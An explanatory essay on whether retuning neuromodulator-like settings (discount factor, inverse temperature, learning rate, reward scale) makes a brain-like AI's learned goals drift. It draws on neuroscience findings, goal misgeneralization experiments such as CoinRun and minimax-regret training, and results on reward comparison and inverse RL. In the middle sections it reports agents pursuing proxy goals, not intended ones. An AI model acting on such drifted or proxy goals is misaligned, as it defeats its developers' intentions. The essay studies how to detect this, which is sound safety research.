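# How far neuromodulatory settings can be changed before a brain-like AI's learned goals drift

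## Learned goals, innate reward and the brain's global settings

Small clusters of neurons, mostly deep in the brain, release chemicals called neuromodulators over wide areas, changing how strongly many other neurons respond and learn. The best known are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. For more than twenty years, some neuroscientists have likened them to the hyperparameters of a reinforcement learning program, the few global numbers that control how the program learns and chooses. An engineer usually sets these numbers before training starts, and they don't store what the program later learns.

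Some AI researchers expect that engineers will one day build AI on the brain's general plan, with a large system that learns nearly everything it knows and a small built-in system that supplies reward. Such an AI would learn its adult goals, under whatever settings were in force at the time, rather than have them written into its code. Retuning means changing a setting after the AI has acquired its goals. The AI may then keep the same goals but pursue them better or worse than before, or its goals may drift, meaning that it comes to pursue something else.

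### Reward, value and choice in a small maze

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. For example, a rat at a fork in a maze can turn left and immediately get food worth 4 units of reward, or turn right into an empty corridor and get food worth 10 at the far end, one step later. The fork and the corridor are called states, a turn to the left or right is an action, and the reward r is the number of units the rat receives at each step, which can be zero.

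A value function, written V, gives for each state the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later reward counting for less. Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, give the standard definition, which comes to this:

V(state) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, the food in the right arm is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a rat standing at the fork, more than the 4 on the left. At γ = 0.3, it is worth 3, less than the near food. The two arms are worth the same at γ = 0.4.

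The rat does not start out with these numbers. It learns them from the prediction error δ, the gap between what it received or newly expects and what it had predicted, and it adds a fraction of that gap to its old estimate:

δ = r + γV(next) − V

V ← V + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and every estimate begins at zero. On its first trip down the right arm, the rat predicts 0 and finds 10, so δ = 10 and the value of the corridor rises to 1. The value of turning right stays at zero, because the corridor still had no value when the rat stepped into it. On the second trip, that step produces an error of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which raises the value of turning right by a tenth of that, to 0.09. The food then gives δ = 9 and raises the value of the corridor to 1.9. With repeated trips, value spreads back from the food to the fork. After 22 visits the corridor has reached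 about 9 of its eventual 10, while the value of turning right rises more slowly.

A value stored for an action and not for a state usually has the letter Q. To turn such values into behaviour, many models use the softmax rule:

P(right) = e^(βQ(right)) / (e^(βQ(right)) + e^(βQ(left)))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strictly choices follow learned values. Doya (2008) explains in *Modulators of decision making* that every action is equally likely at β = 0, and that the agent sticks more closely to the best option it knows as β increases. With learned values of 9 and 4, the rat turns right on 99% of trips at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.1.

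Once trained, the rat passes up food within reach for food it cannot yet see. Its innate reward responds to food but has no link to the right arm of the maze; the rat learned to prefer that arm from experience. This preference is a simple form of learned goal, but a goal in the full sense has to hold across situations, and establishing that requires testing what an agent will give up and when.

### Doya's mapping and its standing

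In 2002 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that each of the four main neuromodulators handles one quantity in these equations: dopamine carries the prediction error δ, serotonin sets the discount factor γ, noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature β, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. The proposal is appealing partly because it fits the anatomy. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), points out that the cells that make these chemicals sit in a few specific places and project broadly across the brain, which suits them to broadcasting a single number. Lee and colleagues call the mapping arguably the most influential of its kind, but possibly too simple. Later evidence has supported some of the four links better than others.

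The evidence is strongest for dopamine. In trained animals, dopamine neurons fire more when reward exceeds the prediction, stay at baseline when it matches, and fall quiet when expected reward does not come. To find the mechanism, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to stimulate one type of neuron in the striatum of untrained mice, in seven patterns, and recorded dopamine. It rose when stimulation began and dipped when stimulation stopped, much as δ does when a prediction rises or falls. The equation's subtraction thus seems to be wired in before the animal has learned anything about the task. For *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) interviewed the Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who thinks the result strengthens the prediction-error account. The proponent of a rival model,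 in which dopamine marks causal relations between events, replied that the result does not entirely rule out his model.

In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) concede that the original prediction-error theory is "probably too simple" but hold that a suitable extension can rescue it. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, published in The Transmitter, argues that some findings conflict with every existing version. Dopamine also differs from the other three neuromodulators because δ is a signal that changes from moment to moment, not a setting. The closest setting is the scale of reward, a factor that multiplies every reward and so changes the size of every error.

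The best recent evidence on noradrenaline in people comes from a drug trial. In *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning*, O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people with Parkinson's disease a single dose of atomoxetine, which keeps noradrenaline active for longer, and a placebo in a separate session. The patients chose between symbols that paid out, or cost them, 50 pence with fixed odds, and the team fitted α and β to their choices. The estimate of β rose from 2.66 to 8.69 on trials with money to win, with no clear change in α. If two options differed in learned value by half a unit, that rise would increase how often patients chose the better one from 79% to 99%. On trials with money to lose, the rise in β was smaller, from 1.38 to 2.49, and less certain. These results are close to what Doya's mapping predicts,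 but they come from a small group of patients.

Studies disagree on whether noradrenaline raises or lowers β. Doya argued that it raises β, based on phasic noradrenaline, the short bursts that accompany focused work on a task. Lee and colleagues based their learning algorithm on the tonic level, the slow background associated with distractible exploration, so in their version β falls as noradrenaline rises. *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*, a review of the brain's main noradrenaline source, also links high tonic firing to exploration. But atomoxetine widened the patients' resting pupils, a common stand-in for the tonic level, and made their choices less exploratory. Noradrenaline also affects the decision threshold, the amount of evidence needed to commit to a choice. Xia, Maheu and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of the decision threshold by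 the locus coeruleus*, found that activating noradrenaline neurons raised this threshold. Dopamine may affect β as well. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* interprets its results with a dietary supplement as consistent with higher background dopamine favouring the known best option, assuming the supplement did change dopamine.

The proposal that acetylcholine sets the learning rate, α, has held up moderately well. *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* reports recordings of acetylcholine and dopamine in rats over three learning tasks. The acetylcholine pattern fitted a salience term, which in some learning models controls how fast a cue gains or loses its associations, and the study concludes that dopamine determines the content of learning and acetylcholine its rate. But Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct spatially organized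 striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction of Pavlovian associations*, found that acetylcholine in one part of the mouse striatum itself tracked prediction errors. When they silenced its release there, the mice became worse at extinction, the unlearning of a cue that no longer predicts reward. If this result generalizes, lowering acetylcholine would make outdated associations last too long, rather than slow all learning evenly as lowering α does.

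The serotonin link is the weakest of the four. Lee and colleagues judged that the evidence does not converge enough to support any single reading, and left serotonin out of their algorithm. Some evidence supports Doya's version, in which serotonin sets γ. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, pooled 68 dopamine and 39 serotonin drug studies in healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of delayed reward by 0.35 standard deviations, as a higher γ would, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.67, so the effect could be close to zero. Serotonin drugs also strengthened learning from punishment by about as much (0.32), which a change in γ alone would give no reason to expect. Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed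 rewards in humans*, gave 42 young adults escitalopram, which raises serotonin, and found that they waited longer for reward once the analysis adjusted for anxiety and session order.

Some of the stronger evidence against treating serotonin as a single global discount factor comes from Doya's own group. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) describes experiments in which light-driven serotonin release made mice wait longer for food. The effect was greatest when the food was likely to come but its timing was uncertain. Stimulation in the orbitofrontal cortex worked nearly as well as stimulation at the source, while stimulation in the nucleus accumbens did not lengthen waiting. A single global discount factor would predict neither the effect of uncertain timing nor the difference between brain areas. The group fit the data better by assuming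 that serotonin makes a mouse overestimate the chance that food is coming. They now conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and resource an animal has available. Plenty of time would favour slower learning, more exploration and less discounting, so serotonin would change α, β and γ together.

Campbell and colleagues locate the discount factor γ in the dopamine circuit, in the balance between the excitation and the inhibition that follow a striatal signal. They estimate it at 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 from one earlier experiment but far from the roughly 0.9 from another. A reward five seconds away keeps 4% of its value at 0.53 and 59% at 0.9, so the value of γ is still unsettled. Researchers also keep proposing other roles for serotonin. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains* describes it as a "prospective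 code for value", close to an expectation of future reward. *Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning* lists discounting, uncertainty, emotional salience and opposition to dopamine among the proposals, and finds the causal relation between serotonin levels and behaviour still unclear.

So the brain does not seem to adjust the four settings separately. Even in 2008, Doya's table of evidence on delayed reward listed dopamine and noradrenaline alongside serotonin. AI designers have freely reassigned the chemical labels. For example, *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, ties its noradrenaline channel to the learning rate and its dopamine channel to exploration. Which chemical is matched to which setting hardly matters for an artificial agent, because γ is a number in the code whatever chemical it most resembles, but it matters a good deal when applying evidence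 from brains to machines. A serotonin study is evidence about retuning γ only to the extent that the drug changed γ and left the other settings alone, which is a lot to assume on present evidence.

### The learner and its built-in teacher

The two-part design comes from an account of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether each region learns from scratch. The learning subsystem is more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It has innate learning algorithms, but its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start at random, and its first outputs are useless. The steering subsystem is the rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of what it does. It makes a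 cold person shiver and a mouse run from a dark shape growing overhead. It also supplies innate reward and, on Byrnes's account, sends settings (hyperparameters) to parts of the learning subsystem.

Adult goals in such a system would be learned because the genome cannot attach rewards directly to the concepts they involve. Byrnes's example is the wish to get out of debt, a concept the steering subsystem lacks. Such concepts form in the cortex over a lifetime, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. It can instead tie reward to what the brainstem's own, cruder senses detect, such as tastes and pain, and the rest is learned from experience. A squirrel and a human have roughly similar learning algorithms, and Byrnes argues that one ends up burying nuts and the other seeking status mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. Innate reward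 also keeps reshaping desires after they have formed, which matters for drift.

Settings also shape learned goals. A rat that grew up with γ = 0.3 would never have come to prefer the right arm of the maze, even with the same innate reward and the same food in the same places. Reward, experience and settings together produce an adult goal, which is not specified directly in the genome or the code.

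An essay in the magazine Asterisk, sympathetic to Byrnes, describes the theory as far from validated in its details. As supporting evidence, it cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this variety if evolution had built many special-purpose rules into those regions.

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of broad human-level ability built on this plan, does not exist yet. Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer enough of both subsystems within a decade or two, though it might take longer. He grants in the Asterisk essay that his model has little relevance to AI safety if large language models are enough for general intelligence, as many in the field believe. He also expects developers, unless someone persuades them otherwise, to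 give a brain-like AGI innate drives unlike those of any animal, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Because no such AGI exists, the evidence on retuning has to come from simple artificial agents, laboratory animals and people on medication. Steady character in people is only limited evidence about a machine with different drives.

### What retuning can change

After long training at γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the rat has stored values of 9 for turning right and 4 for turning left. Retuning can affect the rat in three ways.

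Changing a neuromodulatory setting can change how existing goals affect behaviour. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the share of right turns from 99% to 62%, starting with the next choice, while the stored values are still unchanged. If they remain unchanged until β is raised again, the old behaviour returns immediately.

Changing a setting can also change what the rat learns next. If γ is lowered to 0.3 while β stays at 1 and learning continues, the rat at first behaves exactly as before, because its stored value for turning right is still 9. But the first right turn now produces an error of 0.3 × 10 − 9 = −6, and the error shrinks as the stored value falls. Each right turn changes the stored value by a tenth of the error, so it drops to 8.4, then to 7.86, and falls below 4 on the eighteenth right turn. From then on the rat prefers the near food. Returning γ to 0.9 does not restore the old value.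 The rat would have to relearn it by going down the right arm, which it now tends to avoid.

Retuning can also damage competence, leaving the agent with the same goal but less ability to reach it. Suppose the food lies behind ten forks in a row, each with the same gap in value between the right and the wrong turn. At β = 1 the rat makes all ten correct turns on more than 90% of runs, and at β = 0.1 on fewer than one run in a hundred, although its stored preference for the food is intact. Raising the discount factor γ too far can do similar harm. OIST notes that value estimates grow very large as γ approaches 1. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a value of 10 at γ = 0.9 and of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The prediction error then consists mostly of differences between large, uncertain estimates, the actual reward contributes little to it, and learning takes a long time. An observer who saw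 only a rat wandering about could not tell whether it had lost its goal or its ability to reach it without experiments designed to distinguish the two.

The effect of changing a setting depends heavily on whether the agent is still learning. If learning is switched off in the rat (α = 0), changing γ or the scale of reward has no effect, because both act only through the prediction error, which the rat no longer learns from. Of the settings discussed here, only β still has an effect. This does not guarantee that an engineer can retune a frozen agent without risk to its goals.

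That holds for an agent that looks up stored values. An agent that plans uses a model of the maze to work out the value of each option when it chooses, and it applies γ then. If γ is set to 0.3, it values the food on the right at 3 and the food on the left at 4, so it turns left immediately, even with learning off. This is drift by the definition given earlier, because the agent now pursues different food, but it is reversible, because the planner goes right again when γ is restored. Human brains appear to use both methods, so a change in how a person discounts could show up partly at once and partly over weeks of new learning. Drug studies rarely separate the two effects, because researchers can't switch off a volunteer's learning.

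When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it is copying. According to the Asterisk essay, when the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the learned performance stays fixed.

An artificial agent can also keep adapting after its connection weights are frozen. OIST describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a recurrent neural network, one whose internal activity carries over from step to step, on choices with changing reward odds. After enough training they fixed all its weights, and the network still adapted to new odds because it tracked them in its activity. Large language models do something comparable when they pick up a task from the text they are given. If an engineer freezes such an agent's weights before retuning it, the agent may still adjust to the new setting through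 its activity.

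## Telling a changed goal from a changed skill

The reward an agent collects after retuning is a poor guide to its goals, though it is the easiest thing to measure. At a low β, the rat with ten forks to pass almost never reached its food, although its stored preference for the food was intact. Reward can also stay steady when the goal has changed. If the food always lies at the end of the right arm, a rat that stopped seeking food and began seeking the end of the arm would collect as much as before, and an observer would have to move the food to notice the change.

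AI researchers have mostly encountered this problem in agents whose goals were wrong from the start. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists this as one way a model can end up with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Researchers didn't retune the agents in goal misgeneralization experiments, but they had to separate goals from skills, and a test of retuning needs the same methods.

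### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates each new level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to cross a level from the left, get past enemies and obstacles, and touch a coin. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The team then moved it to random places within reach. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

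The team then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of skill, and reaching the end of a level without the coin as pursuing the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the wrong-goal failures, and larger shares reduced them further. The team also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of a level missed it less often than that, which suggests that they had learned a mixed goal that included a slight preference for the coin.

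Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two learned parts, a critic, which is a value function, and an actor, which chooses the moves. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there. The actor kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned the goal of getting the coin. The rat's choices came straight from its stored values, so the two had to match. A separate actor can make choices that don't match the critic's values, so an engineer who inspects only the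 value function after retuning may misidentify the goal the agent is acting on.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. They tested the method in a small grid world after moving the goal. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading competently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path from a policy that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

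### Training against the worst case

Goals and proxies are hard to tell apart when the situations that distinguish them are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. Suppose a mouse can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but 1% of mazes. A mouse that always heads for that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce a mouse that seeks the corner. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it does depends on what is easy for the agent to learn. Monitoring average reward could also miss a changed goal in a retuned agent, because a complete switch from cheese to the corner would lower the average by no more than 0.01.

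The remedy they tested relies on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the highest reward possible there. An adversary finds levels with high regret for the agent to train on. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more and more of those mazes. The team proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score on any mix of levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes an ideal adversary, a correct reward in the rare levels and the ability to train on them.

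The experimental results were somewhat weaker than the proof. The team built three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the third, keys were scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test, which would show whether the mouse had learned to hoard keys. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and chest worlds and about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner world, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest method, which used a program that solved each level to calculate regret exactly, worked in all three worlds at every share above zero that the team tried, down to one level in 100,000.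 But when the same method had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest world.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how much proxy reward each policy earned. An agent that earns little of the intended reward might be incompetent, but that is no longer a good explanation if it earns a lot of proxy reward in the same levels, as the ordinarily trained agents did. This check takes almost no extra work and would work equally well on a retuned agent.

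### When two reward functions amount to the same goal

Measuring how far a goal has moved requires a standard for when two goals are the same. The usual approach is to describe a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and to ask which policies it favours. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state.

Many different reward functions favour the same policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves every optimal policy as it was. So does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

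R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the corridor in the rat's maze has a potential of 2 and every other state has 0. At γ = 0.9, the rat earns an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering the corridor and loses 2 when it leaves for the food. Turning right is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 9, as before. On longer paths, the potential gained on entering each state cancels the potential lost on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. This cancellation requires the agent to discount with the same γ as the formula, so changing only the agent's γ can change which policy is best.

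Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the full ranking of policies from best to worst. These are positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, such as giving a reward of 10 half the time instead of 5 every time. Any combination of the three also preserves the ranking, and no other change does.

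Keeping the ranking is a stricter standard than keeping the optimal policies. If three foods are worth 10, 4 and 1 to one rat and 10, 1 and 4 to another, both rats take the first food whenever they can. When it runs out, one rat chooses the second food and the other chooses the third. A learned goal has to hold across situations, so the ranking is the better standard for detecting drift.

Skalse and Abate measure how much two reward functions differ with a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison). It groups together reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes. STARC replaces each reward function with the smallest member of its group, the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum. It then scales each result to length 1, so that positive scaling no longer matters, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two. A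 distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

For a rat that repeatedly chooses among the three foods in the same place, the first step amounts to subtracting the average, so values of 10, 4 and 1 become 5, −1 and −4. Doubling all three values leaves the distance from the original at 0. Swapping the values of the two lesser foods gives a distance of 0.33, and values of 1, 7 and 10, which reverse the preferences, give 1. The distance also limits how much an agent that optimizes one reward function can lose by the standard of the other, so a small distance means a small loss at most.

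Rankings and STARC distances both depend on the γ used to calculate them. When a lower γ makes a planning rat switch to the near food, the reward from each food stays the same, so comparing the reward functions before and after would show no difference. To detect this kind of drift, an engineer has to compare the choices that the reward and the setting produce together.

### Reading a goal from behaviour with the wrong discount factor

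An observer has to infer a learned goal from behaviour. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer assumes a rule for how the agent turns reward into choices, then infers the reward from those choices. That rule includes the discount factor γ, and retuning the agent can make the observer's assumed value wrong.

When an engineer lowers the planning rat's γ to 0.3, with β = 1, the rat values the near food at 4 and the far food, after discounting, at 3, so it goes left on 73% of trips. An observer who knows that the near food is worth 4 but still assumes γ = 0.9 would calculate that the far food is worth about 3.3. The observer would mistake the rat's reduced patience for the loss of most of its desire for the far food.

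Even a small error in the γ an observer assumes can lead it to infer a reward function far from the true one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If the observer's γ differs at all from the agent's, the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions has no guaranteed bound below 0.5, whichever γ the distance itself uses. A distance of 0.5 is large, because the two reward functions, once standardised, point 60 degrees apart. The theorem covers any rule for turning reward into behaviour that is unaffected by potential shaping with the rule's own γ. This includes always choosing optimally and applying the softmax rule to optimal values.

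The other conditions are mild. The environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent can reach every state, and in at least one state its action affects what happens next. The true reward can be any function.

Their proof uses potential shaping, which the maze can illustrate. Imagine a second, odd rat that loses 900 on entering the corridor and gains 1,010 from the food at the end. At γ = 0.9, turning right is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9 to this rat, the same as to the ordinary one, so the two behave identically. At γ = 0.89, turning right is worth 8.9 to the ordinary rat and −1.1 to the odd one, which now goes left. Even if the two values of γ were closer together, large enough numbers would make the rats' choices differ. So any error in γ, however small, allows an unlimited error in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate state in the longer paper.

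This is a worst-case result, and the odd rat shows how contrived the worst case can be. An observer who knows that the corridor itself brings neither gain nor loss would get a much better answer. Assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 would then give an estimate of about 10.1 for the far food instead of 10. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the range of possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the observer must then be sure the true reward lies within that range. The designers of a brain-like AI would know a good deal about its innate reward, because they wrote it, but much less about the goals it had learned, which they would be trying to identify.

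Skalse and Abate also proved that the reward functions consistent with an agent's behaviour at one γ include pairs that rank policies in opposite orders at any other γ. So even an observer who knows the old γ and observes the agent perfectly at that setting cannot guarantee a correct prediction at the new one, and the engineer has to test the agent after the change. A wrong assumption about the inverse temperature β matters much less. If everything else is right, it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

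### A test that separates goals from skills

These results suggest a practical procedure for a trained agent.

1. Switch off learning and clear the agent's memory between trials, because a frozen network can still adapt through its internal activity.
2. Record a baseline on two sets of trials. In one set, the intended goal and its likely proxies lie together, so success depends only on skill. In the other they lie apart, and the agent has to choose. Count the trials in which it reaches neither.
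3. Change one setting and repeat both sets.
4. Restore the setting and repeat them again. With learning off, behaviour should return to the baseline. If it doesn't, something other than the setting has changed.
5. Run the whole procedure again, but let the agent learn for a fixed time at the new setting before freezing it. Any difference that remains after the setting is back to normal is something the agent has learned.

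Only the last step can reveal much about γ, the learning rate or the reward scale in an agent that acts on stored values or has a separate actor.

Placing the goal and the proxy at equal distances in the first trials keeps impatience from being mistaken for a changed goal, because discounting then reduces both values by the same factor. Later trials can use unequal distances. Offering at least three options helps identify a change in β. With values of 9, 4 and 1, a softmax agent at β = 1 picks the first over the second 99% of the time and the second over the third 95% of the time. At β = 0.1, those figures fall to 62% and 57%. The preferences keep their order but are weaker, and the log odds are all a tenth as large. If one preference reverses, or shrinks much more than the others, a change in β alone cannot explain it.

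The test should include several proxies, because it is hard to guess which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, in 89% of 102 trials. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their own maze agents generally followed shape more than colour.

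Brown and Young's study comes closest so far to the test described here. They trained more than 100 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. They then ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects placed in mazes, and recorded which object it reached first, if either, within 200 steps. The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, although nothing in the training required this. For each agent, the researchers used some of the pairs to give every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

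Brown and Young trained all their agents with the same settings, including a γ of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and ran each sequence of objects once. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reused Langosco and colleagues' settings, including a γ of 0.999, so that its results would be comparable with theirs. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) varied γ and other settings, but measured how well agents performed in new levels, not what they were pursuing. No published study seems to have varied the settings while testing which goal an agent follows. Brown and Young's design could do this with little adaptation, by keeping the same object in the second stage of training and changing a setting instead.

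## Changing the scale of reward

Drugs can raise dopamine across much of the brain, but the equations of reinforcement learning have no term for dopamine itself. Extra dopamine might multiply every reward, or only the reward from one innate drive, such as hunger. It might instead multiply the prediction error or add a constant to it. These changes affect learned goals differently, and a single drug, such as one for Parkinson's disease, could cause several at once.

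### Multiplying every reward

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by the same positive number c. Each term in the definition of value contains one reward, so c comes out as a common factor:

V_new = cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + … = c × V

All values grow or shrink in the same proportion, so the best option stays the same. An agent that always takes the best option will behave exactly as before once it has learned the new values.

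Multiplying every reward by a constant c changes how a softmax agent behaves, because its choices depend on the size of the gap between values. The agent now chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βcQ), where Q is the option's original value, so multiplying rewards by c has the same effect on its choices as multiplying β by c. For example, an agent with β = 5 choosing between options worth 1.0 and 0.8 picks the better one 73% of the time. At c = 0.1 that falls to 52%, and at c = 10 it rises to over 99.9%, as if the engineer had changed β to 0.5 or 50.

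This makes the two settings hard to tell apart from choices alone. For trials where participants could win money, O'Callaghan and colleagues explained atomoxetine's effect by a higher β, but a reward scale 3.3 times as large would have fitted the choices about as well. In an agent that acts on stored values, we could tell the two apart by switching learning off.

With learning on, the agent takes time to adjust to a new c, and its preferences can be misleading while it does. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 always takes the option with the higher stored value, and the engineer halves all reward. The agent's stored values are still 1.0 and 0.8, but the options are now worth 0.5 and 0.4. At first it keeps choosing the better option, so only that option's stored value falls, reaching 0.795 after five choices. The agent then switches to the lesser option, which still has a stored value of 0.8. It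 takes the lesser option 14 times in all before settling on the better one for good. A test of the agent's goals during this period could record drift that would have gone away by itself.

For some agents, scaling all reward can also permanently change the favourite. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with 1/β as the weight of the bonus. For an agent with this policy, a room with n equally good actions is worth (ln n)/β more than any one of them. Suppose β = 10, one door leads to a single option worth 1.0, and another leads to three options worth 0.8 each. Ignoring delay, the second door is worth 0.8 + 0.11 = 0.91, and the agent picks the first door 71% of the time. If the engineer halves all reward, the first door is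 worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0.4 + 0.11 = 0.51, because the bonus has not shrunk. The agent now slightly prefers the second door and picks the first 48% of the time.

### Multiplying one drive

A brain-like AI would probably have several innate drives, and a change that reaches only one of them can alter which goal wins. Suppose a rat has drives for food and for company. The left arm of its maze offers 3 units of food reward and 5 of company, the right arm offers 9 of food and 1 of company, and both are equally far away. The right arm wins by 10 to 8. Now multiply the reward from company by k:

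left = 3 + 5k  
right = 9 + k

The two are equal when 4k = 6, so the crossover is at k = 1.5. At β = 1, a rat that has learned the new values goes right 88% of the time at k = 1, 50% at k = 1.5 and 12% at k = 2. This is drift in the full sense, because the rat gives up food it used to prefer.

In general, the crossover is one option's advantage on the unchanged drives divided by the other's advantage on the changed drive, so it depends on what the options offer. If the right arm had 4.5 units of company instead of 1, the agent would choose the left arm only when k exceeded 12. An engineer can't find a safe range for a drive without knowing which choices the agent will face.

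Scaling rewards without scaling penalties can also change what an animal chooses. Suppose a rat values food at 10 and an electric shock at -12. Taking the shock to get the food is a net loss of 2, and it remains a loss if both values double. But if a drug amplifies only the value of the food, the rat will accept the shock once the multiplier exceeds 1.2. A drug that seems to raise "all reward" may therefore be changing the balance between drives.

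Bodies routinely make changes of this kind. Hunger increases the worth of food, and thirst increases the worth of water. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* describes a model in which the state of the body helps determine how much a reward is worth, using salt as one example. The change in worth also affects dopamine neurons. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution pushed their firing below baseline in rats with normal sodium levels, and the rats licked less. When the same rats were short of sodium, the solution produced larger peaks of firing than the team had seen for sugar.

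### Multiplying the prediction error

If extra dopamine multiplies the prediction error by k, the update becomes

V ← V + αkδ

which is the ordinary rule with a learning rate of αk. The estimate stops moving, on average, when the average error is zero. Multiplying zero by k still gives zero, so the estimate settles in the same place. Take a reward of 10, an estimate that starts at zero and α = 0.1. After ten visits the estimate is 6.5. It would be 8.9 if k were 2 and 4.0 if k were 0.5, but it approaches 10 in every case. Doubling the reward itself would have taken it towards 20.

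This holds only within limits. When αk exceeds 2, each correction overshoots the truth by more than the original error, so the estimate gets further from the truth with each update. At α = 0.1, k would have to exceed 20 for this to happen. The multiplier also has to be the same for good and bad surprises, because learning more from one than the other changes where estimates settle.

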